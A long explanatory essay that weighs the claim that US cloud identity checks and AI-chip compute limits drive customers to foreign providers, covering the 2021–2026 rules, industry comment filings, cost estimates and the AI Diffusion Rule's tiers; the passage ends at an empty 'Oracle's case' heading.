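# The claim that US identity checks and compute limits drive cloud customers to foreign providers

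## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

US companies rent computing power to customers worldwide. Since 2021, the US government has proposed or imposed rules that make these companies check who their foreign customers are, report those who train large AI models, or limit how much computing power customers abroad can get. Cloud companies, chip makers and trade groups have repeatedly argued that such rules push customers towards foreign providers and so damage the security they are meant to protect.

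The objection dates from the start of the rulemaking. In September 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the public how it should carry out identity checks on foreign cloud customers and received 21 comments. Some commenters warned that foreign customers might move to companies headquartered in other countries if the US government threatened to block accounts, according to the summary in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls.

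### Renting computers

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, describes a shared pool of servers, storage and networks. Customers draw on the pool without dealing with the provider's staff, pay for what they use and release the capacity when they finish. They generally do not know which machine they are using, though they may be able to choose the country or data center.

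Mell and Grance distinguished three kinds of service by how much the customer controls. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email. With platform as a service, the customer runs its own applications, using programming tools the provider supports. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the most basic kind, the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs whatever software it chooses, including the operating system. The identity rules concern IaaS. The same rented machine can host an online shop, train an AI model or launch an attack, and the provider may not know which.

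### Attackers who rent US servers

On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). According to the order, foreign attackers rent servers from US providers and use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure. By the time investigators get the provider's records through legal process, the attackers have destroyed the evidence and moved to other servers. Foreign resellers, who buy US capacity and rent it out again, make the attackers even harder to find because they may never have recorded who their customers were.

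Attackers also have reasons to prefer US servers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), said that these servers are stable and high-quality, and that their traffic may arouse less suspicion. US law also treats surveillance of domestic and foreign infrastructure differently, which attackers may exploit.

It is harder to say how large the problem was. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, O'Brien (2021) asserted that abuse of US IaaS had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years. He named only the break-ins at two US firms, FireEye and SolarWinds, and gave no count, so the statement is good evidence of how the White House saw the problem but poor evidence of its size.

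Trump's remedy was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to establish and verify who its customer is before or while serving it. The model is the rules for banks. As Mayer Brown explains, a US bank must take a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It then checks these against a document such as a passport, or another source such as a credit agency, until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. It also needs a procedure for customers whose identity it cannot verify.

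Trump wanted cloud providers to record each customer's name, national identification number, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They would also log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, and the time of each visit. This would have been a considerable change, since commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers had no uniform practice and normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

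Besides identity checks, the order provided for "special measures", which let the Commerce Secretary ban or set conditions on accounts from particular countries or people. Before choosing one, the Secretary must consider whether it would create a "significant competitive disadvantage" for US providers. The worry about lost business was therefore part of the policy from the start, although for identity checks the order mentions only avoiding an undue burden on providers.

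### Companies that rent the chips they may not buy

Export controls on AI chips gave Washington another reason, largely unrelated to hacking, to look at cloud providers. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring export licences.

An export licence is government permission to send a given item to a given recipient abroad. BIS keeps a list of controlled items. A company that wants to ship one checks whether the destination, recipient or intended use calls for a licence, and applies if it does. Officials review the application either under a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, on its merits. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a switch from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026 for some chip sales to China.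 BIS can also approve a data center in advance as a "validated end user", which lets US exporters ship to it without a separate licence each time.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the office receiving the chips is elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). These companies are the main restricted customers, meaning those the rules aim to keep from advanced computing power.

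For years these controls covered buying chips but not renting them. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on the same chip in a third country's data center. BIS's newest rule is meant to close that route, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

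### Measuring computing power

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia, for example, designed its H20 chip to stay under the US limits. Wccftech, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, put the chip's speed at 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by its bit length gives 2,368, so the chip doesn't score higher just for working on shorter, less precise numbers. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, lists 2,400 and 4,800 among the thresholds in the US rules, equal to 150 and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H20 falls just below the lower threshold,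 but the US government later required a licence to sell it to China anyway.

TPP is useful for regulating clouds because it can be added up across chips to measure a whole cluster. The think tank IFP argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the power of a single chip has limited strategic importance where a buyer can connect many of them into a cluster. The 2026 remote-access rule applies above 12 million TPP, or about 5,070 H20s. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule would have set country allocations of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is equivalent to more than 330,000 H20s.

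TPP counts arithmetic and ignores how fast a chip moves data to and from memory. IFP notes that memory speed is usually the bottleneck for running a finished model, while arithmetic is usually the bottleneck for training one. Two clouds with equal TPP can therefore differ a good deal in value to a customer.

### The rules in order

- January 2021: Executive Order 13984 calls for identity checks on foreign IaaS customers.
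- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced computing chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS revises and widens those controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in the Federal Register.
- October 2023: Executive Order 14110, signed by President Joe Biden, adds reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.
- January 2024: BIS publishes the 2024 identity proposal to carry out both executive orders.
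- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and country limits for AI chips; in May it announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- January 2026: BIS opens some chip sales to China to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: the 2026 remote-access rule requires licences for chips in data centers that supply much computing power to restricted customers.

### The five links

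Customer diversion is a customer's move from a US provider to a non-US one because of a US rule. The full term is necessary because officials and lawyers use "diversion" for other things. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to the risk of "advanced chip diversion to China", meaning smuggling and similar leaks. Chip diversion in this sense occurs when controlled chips reach a buyer or user who is not allowed to have them. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), uses the verb for factories that switch from making chips for US customers to making them for China. A warning about customer diversion is an argument against tighter rules, which warnings about "diversion risk" in government documents usually support.

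The claim that customer diversion makes a rule harmful to US security has five links:

1. The rule burdens lawful customers. An identity check costs a customer time and privacy. A limit on computing power can leave it with nothing to rent.
2. A usable alternative exists. Some non-US provider has enough capacity, of good enough quality, at a price the customer can bear.
3. Customers switch because of the rule. They might have left anyway, over price or for the sake of digital sovereignty, the aim of keeping a country's data and computing under its own law and suppliers.
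4. The new provider is worse for US security than the old one.
5. The loss exceeds what the rule gains, in attackers caught or deterred and in computing power kept from restricted customers.

The first three links make up a commercial claim that US companies lose business. The security claim requires all five links, so it can be false even if the commercial claim is true. A company's evidence of lost sales can support only the first three links. If each link had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The links are not independent, since a good alternative makes switching more likely, but the calculation shows why the conclusion can be doubtful even when every step is plausible.

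The third link also works differently for the two kinds of rule. A customer who dislikes an identity check can still stay, so someone has to show that the check was the deciding reason for leaving. A customer whom a US provider may no longer supply cannot stay, so the third link needs almost no further proof, and the main dispute is whether anyone else can supply the computing power.

The fifth link has a long history in export policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes two camps. One holds that controls make US firms less competitive and reduce their market share, and that the damage to the economy can in turn damage security. The other replies that security concerns must come first. Current law is somewhat closer to the first camp. *50 U.S.C. § 4811* makes it US policy to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the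 economy, but it does not specify how much lost business outweighs a given gain in security.

### Foreign availability

US export regulations contain a formal counterpart to the second link, called foreign availability. In the early Cold War, US officials recognised that controls would fail if the United States alone imposed them and buyers could freely get the same goods elsewhere, according to a history published by the National Academies. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that by 1988 Congress had barred the government from keeping a unilateral national security control where foreign availability existed.

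The present test is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The Commerce Secretary must decide whether a comparable item meets four criteria:

- the country in question can in fact get it;
- it comes from a non-US source;
- there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective;
- its quality is comparable, which includes function, performance, maintainability and service life.

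A claimant therefore has to support each point with credible evidence, not just show that a foreign rival exists. Even after a finding of foreign availability, the President can keep the control on national security grounds. The President must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to cut off the supply.

The test and the second link both depend on whether someone the United States refuses can get enough of a good enough substitute from another source. The test fits cloud services imperfectly. The regulation covers only items controlled for national security, so it doesn't cover identity checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that remote computing was not an export. For countries such as China, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet military needs rather than commercial demand. The procedure also appears to be little used. BIS's *Submission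 for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated paperwork notice, allows for two respondents, at 255 hours each. Still, the criteria are a sensible standard for evidence about clouds, and they require much more than showing that Chinese or European providers exist.

### Who leaves, and for where

"Customers" covers three groups, and the same departure means something different for each.

Third-country customers are lawful customers based outside both the United States and the countries under US chip restrictions, such as a Norwegian shipping company or a Kenyan bank. The industry's argument is strongest for these customers because the rules are not aimed at them. If one leaves, a US provider loses revenue without keeping out an attacker or a restricted customer.

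The rule is meant to make restricted customers leave US providers. Their leaving counts against the rule only if they find comparable computing power elsewhere, or if their spending builds up a competitor that would otherwise have stayed small. A customer's location can be misleading, since the Singapore office of a Chinese company is a restricted customer. A figure for business lost in Singapore could therefore include both restricted and unrestricted customers.

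If malicious users, who rent servers to attack others, go abroad, they lose access to high-quality, inconspicuous US machines, but US investigators can no longer demand records from a US provider. Some malicious users may not leave at all. A few of the 2021 commenters expected skilled attackers to get around identity checks, in which case the rule would achieve little and lawful customers would bear the burden.

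Where a customer moves matters as much as who the customer is. Industry warnings rely most on the prospect of customers moving to Chinese clouds, because the money would go to a strategic rival and US investigators would be unlikely to obtain the records. A move to a European cloud costs a US company just as much, but the customer is then subject to the laws of governments that are mostly US allies. Executive Order 13984 reflects this difference by requiring the Secretary, when judging a country, to consider whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and how successful US investigators have been in getting information there.

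Other domestic clouds, run by local companies in places such as the Gulf states or India, are harder to classify. If they use US chips, export controls can still apply. Morrison Foerster explains that the 2026 remote-access rule covers the listed chips wherever they are, even when they are built into foreign-made equipment. A customer who moves to such a cloud has left a US company but is still using computers that BIS can regulate. The fourth link therefore depends on whose chips the new provider uses as well as on the provider's nationality.

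## How did industry argue against identity checks?

Companies and trade groups spelled out the claim in their comments on the identity proposal, which the Commerce Department's BIS published on 29 January 2024 and left open for comment until 29 April. Many of their objections concern details of the proposal, some of which go well beyond checking a foreign customer's identity.

### What the proposal asked of providers

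The duties applied to every US person or company selling infrastructure as a service, including resellers. Commerce left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, as several commenters had asked in 2021, but otherwise kept the scope broad. The Federal Register text covered free trials, proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their readers).

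Each provider would write and follow a customer identification program (CIP), a KYC procedure suited to its size and risks. It would first find out whether a new customer and all its major owners were US persons. If they were, it would not have to do anything more under the rule. If not, it would have to collect most of what Trump's 2021 order had listed, from names and payment details to a log of IP addresses, and ask where the customer would use the service. After public feedback, Commerce dropped national identification numbers from the list because it agreed that checking them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish who someone was.

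The provider would then verify the customer's identity to much the same standard as a bank does, using documents or other means. If it couldn't verify a customer, it could refuse the account or allow restricted use while it tried again. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year.

For a corporate customer, the proposed checks also covered its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. A Delaware start-up whose French founder owned 30 percent would therefore have come under the rule, although the company was American. At most four people can each own 25 percent of a company, and a widely held company may have no owner that large. The number of people with substantial control has no such limit, and Commerce asked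 the public how to define the phrase.

Foreign resellers had to run their own identification programs. The US provider would certify these to Commerce each year and hand over copies within ten days of a request. If the provider knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers also had 15 days to report a foreign customer if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the customer was training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the estimated amount of computation, the start and end dates of training, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and list security breaches affecting the weights over the past four years. Commerce did not say how large a model had to be, but planned to publish the technical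 conditions later.

Providers could get an exemption from the identification duties, but not from the AI reports, by running what Commerce called an abuse deterrence program. They would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, then watch for them and respond. Before granting an exemption, Commerce would consider whether the provider shared data with an industry consortium and voluntarily helped investigators. Because Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time, it was a doubtful reason to invest in such a program.

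### From blocked accounts to identity checks

According to Commerce, the commenters who warned about lost business in 2021 were talking about special measures, the power to ban or restrict accounts, not identity checks. Commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, although most expected the rules to burden providers. The original claim was easier to support than the one about identity checks, because a customer whose account the government blocks has to leave.

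In December 2022 the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of company executives, to study how foreign attackers abuse US infrastructure. The resulting report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), applied the earlier warning to identity checks. Some people who briefed the committee said that privacy worries could strengthen European efforts at digital sovereignty and drive customers away from US providers. Unlike the 2021 summary, the report also named likely winners. It recorded a concern that Chinese clouds such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection.

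NSTAC concluded that the identity checks in Trump's order would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. The committee approved its recommendations in late September 2023 (Blumenfeld, 2023, *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*), four months before Commerce published the proposal.

A briefer told NSTAC that another government's KYC requirement had significantly hurt the briefer's business in that country because customers did not want to hand over the extra information. This passage is the most valuable one for the customer-diversion claim because it reports something that had happened, whereas nearly everything else on the subject is prediction. But NSTAC named neither the company nor the country and gave no figure, so nobody outside the committee can check the account. It also did not say whether the customers went to a rival or just stopped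 buying.

NSTAC also observed that no comparable identity requirements existed abroad for internet companies. This helps the industry's case, because a cloud customer who objected to American identity checks could find a foreign provider that did not require them. Bank customers can't avoid checks as easily by going abroad, since banks in other countries require much the same information.

The committee's evidence supports the conclusion that the benefit of identity checks was unproven, but not its stronger claim that they were "unlikely to decrease" abuse, even if its reasoning about determined attackers is plausible. NSTAC conceded that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the trade-offs and that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. Some government briefers thought standard customer records would help them monitor threats, but at least one said there were no data on whether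 the checks would be useful. According to a meeting summary (NSTAC, 2023), executives of Amazon, which would have had to run the checks, and the chip maker Broadcom chaired the subcommittee behind the report. The White House had also asked for ideas that kept a voluntary, industry-led model, so the task itself partly favored voluntary measures.

### The comments of April 2024

The committee's report became the main evidence in the next round of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a large general business lobby, urged the Commerce Department to consider the report's findings and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. A think tank and a trade association, which also relied on the report, made the fullest arguments about lost customers. Their agreement with NSTAC does not independently confirm its findings, because all of them draw on the same closed briefings.

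The think tank was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The central claim of its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* is only that law-abiding foreign customers "might simply opt" for a non-US provider. ITIF gave two reasons why.

One argument was that identity checks would delay sign-ups. Few customers have an electronic identity that a provider can check automatically, so staff would have to remotely examine passports and business registrations in many languages, which most cloud providers have never done. A customer used to renting a server in minutes might have to wait, while a foreign rival could offer immediate access. ITIF did not test this argument, which one could do by, for instance, timing sign-ups at providers that already check identity.

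The other was fear of the US government. ITIF said that foreign customers often worry about American access to their systems and data, and that the new authority would add to this worry. It compared the authority to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that requires US providers to hand over data in response to legal process even when they store it abroad. European governments have used that law to justify rules that disadvantage US clouds. ITIF warned that the duty to report AI training could become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting".

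This fear applies more to the AI rules than to the identity rules. Under the identity rules, the provider would keep a customer's details and give them to investigators on request, whereas under the AI rules it would send the customer's name, payment details and training plans to Commerce without being asked. Foreign AI developers have an obvious commercial reason to dislike that. Such developers are few, but customers training very large models spend heavily on computing, so losing even a handful could hurt a provider's revenue.

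The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, or i2Coalition, is a trade association whose members include cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) made a fuller and more confident argument than ITIF's. i2Coalition argued that US providers would have to rebuild their sign-up pages, systems and sales processes, while foreign rivals would not and could therefore offer easier sign-up and lower prices. It expected the shift to be sharpest among business customers, who would have to disclose sensitive facts about their ownership and keep them up to date. It also warned that customers who left might choose providers with weaker security or more exposure to foreign government influence, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

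This covers most of the steps in the security argument, from burden to harm. The weak point is the prediction that business customers would leave. They would face the most intrusive questions, and i2Coalition is probably right that many would resent the questions. But they also tend to have the most software to move, and a company that already answers its bank's questions about ownership may not move its systems to avoid answering them again. i2Coalition gave no example of a business that had left a provider, or threatened to, over such a request.

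Commerce put the cost of an identity check at $39. That is nearly eight months of revenue from a customer paying $5 a month, but less than 1% of one month's revenue from a customer paying $5,000. If providers passed on the cost or stopped taking small foreign accounts, hobbyists and tiny firms would leave first. A fixed set-up cost is also harder for a small web host to absorb than for Amazon or Microsoft, so some customers might move from small US providers to large ones. i2Coalition's members would lose that business, though it would stay in the United States.

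Several commenters extended the argument to Americans. ITIF and i2Coalition pointed out that a foreigner could avoid the checks by claiming to be American, so providers would have to verify Americans too. i2Coalition said civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation and expected cautious providers to demand documents from everyone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that Commerce had no authority to make providers collect and keep information on transactions involving only US persons.

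The boldest prediction came from the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, which told Commerce in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule would "necessarily push most Americans to opt out" of domestic services. The group offered no evidence, and the claim is hard to believe. People already give much of the required information when they buy anything online with a card, and Commerce believed that many providers already collected it.

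Other objectors focused on privacy. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about having providers collect and disclose information on their users. i2Coalition and several other associations also wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking her to reconsider.

i2Coalition cited 2021 comments in which Microsoft described its existing efforts to prevent abuse, and others in which the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, described dedicated teams of experts looking for signs of malicious use. i2Coalition argued that identity checks would take money and staff away from this work. That would weaken security even if no customers left.

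### Who was in favour

Many of the 2021 commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of services, according to the Federal Register summary, and some urged Commerce to grant no exemptions, arguing that exemptions would defeat the order's purpose. Many also wanted the rules to help law enforcement get data on domain names, which had become harder to obtain since the European Union's privacy regulation took effect.

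The Motion Picture Association supported a broad rule. According to i2Coalition, which strongly disagreed with that reading, the association's February 2022 filing applied the definition of IaaS to web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing, among other services. The film studios presumably wanted to find the people behind pirate sites, which has little to do with state-backed hackers. Their support shows that some US businesses expected to gain from identity checks, but not whether cloud customers would tolerate them.

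### Two very different bills

Commerce and i2Coalition disagreed about nearly every number that goes into the cost of the rule.

| | Commerce's estimate | i2Coalition's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the census category it thought more fitting |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 to 1,000 | Many orders of magnitude more, if web hosting counts |
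| One identity check | 20 minutes, $39 | $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days, at banks |
| Setting up the program | 80 hours, $9,440 | Upwards of $1 million and at least a year of engineering, for a smaller company |
| Total annual cost | $270,672 to $171.7 million | None given |

Commerce reached its $39 figure by multiplying twenty minutes by $118 an hour, which is an operations manager's average wage doubled to cover benefits and overheads. The wage is reasonable, but the assumed number of accounts is too low, at least for the biggest firms. Commerce said that four large providers dominated the market, yet it used the same ceiling of 1,000 new accounts a year for them as for a small reseller. NSTAC, by contrast, described providers looking for threats across potentially millions of accounts.

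If a large provider opened a million new foreign accounts in a year, checking them at Commerce's rate of twenty minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or the full working time of some 170 people, and cost $39 million. Commerce's upper estimate for a single firm's checks was $38,940.

Commerce also erred in the other direction, by counting too many firms. Almost all of the 1,837 firms in its upper count are telecommunications resellers, and Commerce acknowledged that most of these probably do not sell IaaS. The high total therefore combines too many firms with too few accounts for the firms that matter, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

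The estimates of set-up costs differ even more, by a factor of about a hundred. i2Coalition's figure of a million dollars comes from one unnamed member and cannot be checked, but the association said the work would involve hiring an identity-verification vendor and building that vendor's checks into the sign-up process. Secure storage for the records would cost extra. Commerce's estimate of $9,440 covers 80 hours of an operations manager's time to develop a program and no engineers' time. That is almost certainly too low for a provider that has never verified identities. A million dollars may be about right for some small companies and too high for others that buy a ready-made service. Even at a million dollars each, Commerce's core group of 25 providers would have paid a one-time total of $25 million, which would be a minor expense for the largest of them.

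### Are bank reviews a fair comparison?

Industry's argument relied most on the figure of $500 to $4,500 per review, which makes Commerce's estimate look absurd. The figure comes from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to financial institutions and so has some interest in showing that reviews are slow and expensive.

The survey almost certainly measured investigations of corporate clients, in which the bank looks into ownership and often the business itself. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff working on KYC, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even with 500 staff and 4,000 reviews, the most efficient combination, each employee would complete only eight reviews a month, or one every two and a half working days. Banks don't spend that long on a person opening a current account, and such customers don't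 wait 210 days.

NSTAC noted that people open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts and said it could not obtain any data to support a comparison between the two sectors. ITIF, which opposed the rule as firmly as i2Coalition, considered banking a bad or at least incomplete model, mainly because banks see the content of transactions while cloud providers generally cannot see what their customers are doing.

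i2Coalition was not consistent on the point. In arguing that the rule would be expensive, it treated bank reviews as a guide to what cloud providers would pay. In arguing that the rule would not work, it complained that neither Commerce nor NSTAC had found evidence that bank KYC rules offered a useful comparison. If the comparison fails for benefits, it needs some defence before it can serve for costs.

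The bank figures are still somewhat relevant, because the proposal borrowed its structure from banking and required providers to identify beneficial owners and keep verifying customers' details over time. Checking a foreign company owned through several layers of other companies would take far longer than twenty minutes and could well cost a few hundred dollars. Commerce's figure may be too high for a student renting a small server with a credit card and a passport, if software does most of the checking. The average depends on the mix of customers, which neither side estimated.

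### The loss that nobody counted

ITIF and i2Coalition both argued that the rule would hurt US competitiveness, but neither gave a figure for customers lost or likely to be lost. The Consumer Choice Center gave no calculation to support its claim about "most Americans". Nobody could have measured the rule's effects directly, because it did not exist yet. But providers could have surveyed their foreign customers, or compared sign-ups before and after they introduced their own identity checks. The briefer who told NSTAC about losses under another government's rule presumably had sales figures. The companies with the most to gain from such evidence either did not have it or chose not to publish it. The filings therefore make customer diversion plausible but do not establish its size.

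Commerce answered the 2021 warning about lost business in only one sentence of the Federal Register notice. It said it had looked at the Treasury's sanctions procedures, among other sources, and tried to keep down the costs to US businesses. Like Trump's order, the proposal required the Secretary to consider competitive disadvantage before imposing a special measure. It had no equivalent requirement for identity checks, even though the warnings by then covered those checks too.

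The impact analysis has seven categories of cost, from reading the rule to processing reports from abroad. All are paperwork and staff time, and none covers revenue lost when customers leave. Commerce also assumed that foreign resellers would comply and anticipated no impact beyond the cost of complying, though it admitted that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were.

i2Coalition was therefore right to say that Commerce had not considered the harm to competitiveness. The benefits were missing too, however. Commerce wrote that it lacked the data to put a precise monetary value on them, and fell back on the observation that cyberattacks are costly and becoming more frequent. It did not estimate how many attacks the checks would prevent or how many investigations they would help. An official who wanted to know whether the security gained was worth the customers lost would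 have found neither quantity in the analysis.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce had expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, but it does not seem to have issued one. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the measure as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

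Trump had already revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025. That order was the legal basis for the AI training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump himself had issued in 2021.

The identity proposal's status after March 2025 is less clear. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a bulletin from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists two Commerce rulemakings as withdrawn, and the identity proposal is not one of them. This is only weak evidence that the proposal is still formally pending, because the bulletin is undated and an agency can leave a proposal pending for years without withdrawing it. As of late 2026, the proposal is most likely dormant, neither adopted nor formally abandoned.

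If so, no US provider has ever had to run these checks, and the predictions of 2024 remain untested. Any foreign customer who has left a US cloud since then did so for reasons other than complying with this rule.

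## How did the claim change when the rules limited computing power?

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most of the world could get. Trade groups had predicted in 2024 that irritated individual customers would leave US clouds. Companies now predicted that whole countries denied American chips would build their AI on Chinese ones.

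### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on where the chips were going and who would own them. BIS wanted the largest clusters, which can train the most advanced models, to stay in the United States and a few allied countries. It also wanted to stop chips from being diverted to China, because Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad.

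Companies and analysts described the result as three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, provided they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, about 140 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Yemen.
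- Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The existing near-ban on chip sales to them continued.

The new limits applied to tier 2 countries. Chips could reach these countries by four routes, shown here with rough equivalents in Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip at the time. The conversions come from *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

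| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Nationally approved operator | Rising to 5.06 billion TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 |
| Universally approved operator | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one tier 2 country, 25 percent in all of tier 2 | Depends on the company's size |

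The low-volume exception let a buyer import a limited number of chips each year with paperwork but no licence. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion recorded as the rule came out, put the price at about $30,000 per chip, which made the limit worth about $50 million a year. That was plenty for a hospital or a university but very little for a cloud company. The limit applied to the ultimate owner of the chips, so all the chips that a cloud company's customers shared counted towards that company's limit.

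Under the ordinary route, BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and then refuse them. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its limit doubled. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said on ChinaTalk that the limit would let any tier 2 country build a machine the size of the newest US nuclear-weapons supercomputer, which has 44,000 processors. But a country buying newer chips would reach the limit with fewer of them. Patel and colleagues calculated that 790 million TPP would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, an investment of roughly $1 billion.

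The two approval schemes matter most for judging industry's claim. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips belonging to approved operators did not count against a country's limit, so a tier 2 country could host far more than 50,000 H100s as long as approved companies owned the rest. Only companies based in tier 1 could get universal approval, which covered data centers in every country outside tier 3. US companies with universal approval had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. A company based in tier 2 could apply for national approval, one country at a time, if its government reached an arrangement with the US government. BIS set the limits for national approval so that these companies' clusters would stay about a year behind the largest ones.

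Approval came with heavy duties. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, reproduces them in full. Operators had to meet the security standards that the US government uses for its own sensitive data, pay for a yearly outside audit, count their chips for BIS every six months, and keep records for five years. Nationally approved operators also had to hand over customer lists. All approved operators had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips, so a company in the Gulf or India could not easily keep Huawei processors as a backup in case US policy changed.

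BIS also restricted the training of models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If a company based outside tier 1 wanted to rent computers for such training, the US cloud provider was to treat the order as a warning sign that the customer might take the finished model abroad without a licence. The provider had to ask about the customer's plans and, if necessary, apply for a licence. Approved operators needed permission to do any such work for these customers. These restrictions would have affected few customers, since training a model of this size costs at least $100 million in computing.

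### From reluctant customers to refused countries

Once a country has reached its limit, the main dispute is whether anyone else could supply enough computing power of good enough quality, which is the second step in industry's argument.

In the published rule, BIS considered foreign supply for AI models but not for chips. It exempted models below the 10^26 threshold partly because foreign sources already offered them and a control would be ineffective. The formal foreign-availability test did not require it to make a similar assessment for chips, because BIS imposed the worldwide licence on grounds of "regional stability", not national security. BIS expected exporters to make 800 additional filings and estimated the paperwork involved, but not the exporters' lost sales.

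"Refused" also overstates what would have happened to most tier 2 customers. The limits applied to chips installed in a country, so a bank in Kenya could have kept renting machines in Virginia or Ireland. Approved operators could also have rented out computers for running AI models without a new restriction. Remote machines are not always a full substitute, because distance slows responses and some governments want data kept at home. But Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who became the rule's best-known defender, argued on ChinaTalk that the delay matters little for the most advanced models, whose calculations already take a while.

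Some countries would have found chips easier to get. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a licence for every controlled chip since 2023, but Patel and colleagues noted that the low-volume exception would let them place small orders without one. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had faced no such limits, would have lost the most. The claim that US rules drive countries away therefore fits Southeast Asia better than the Gulf.

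### Oracle's case

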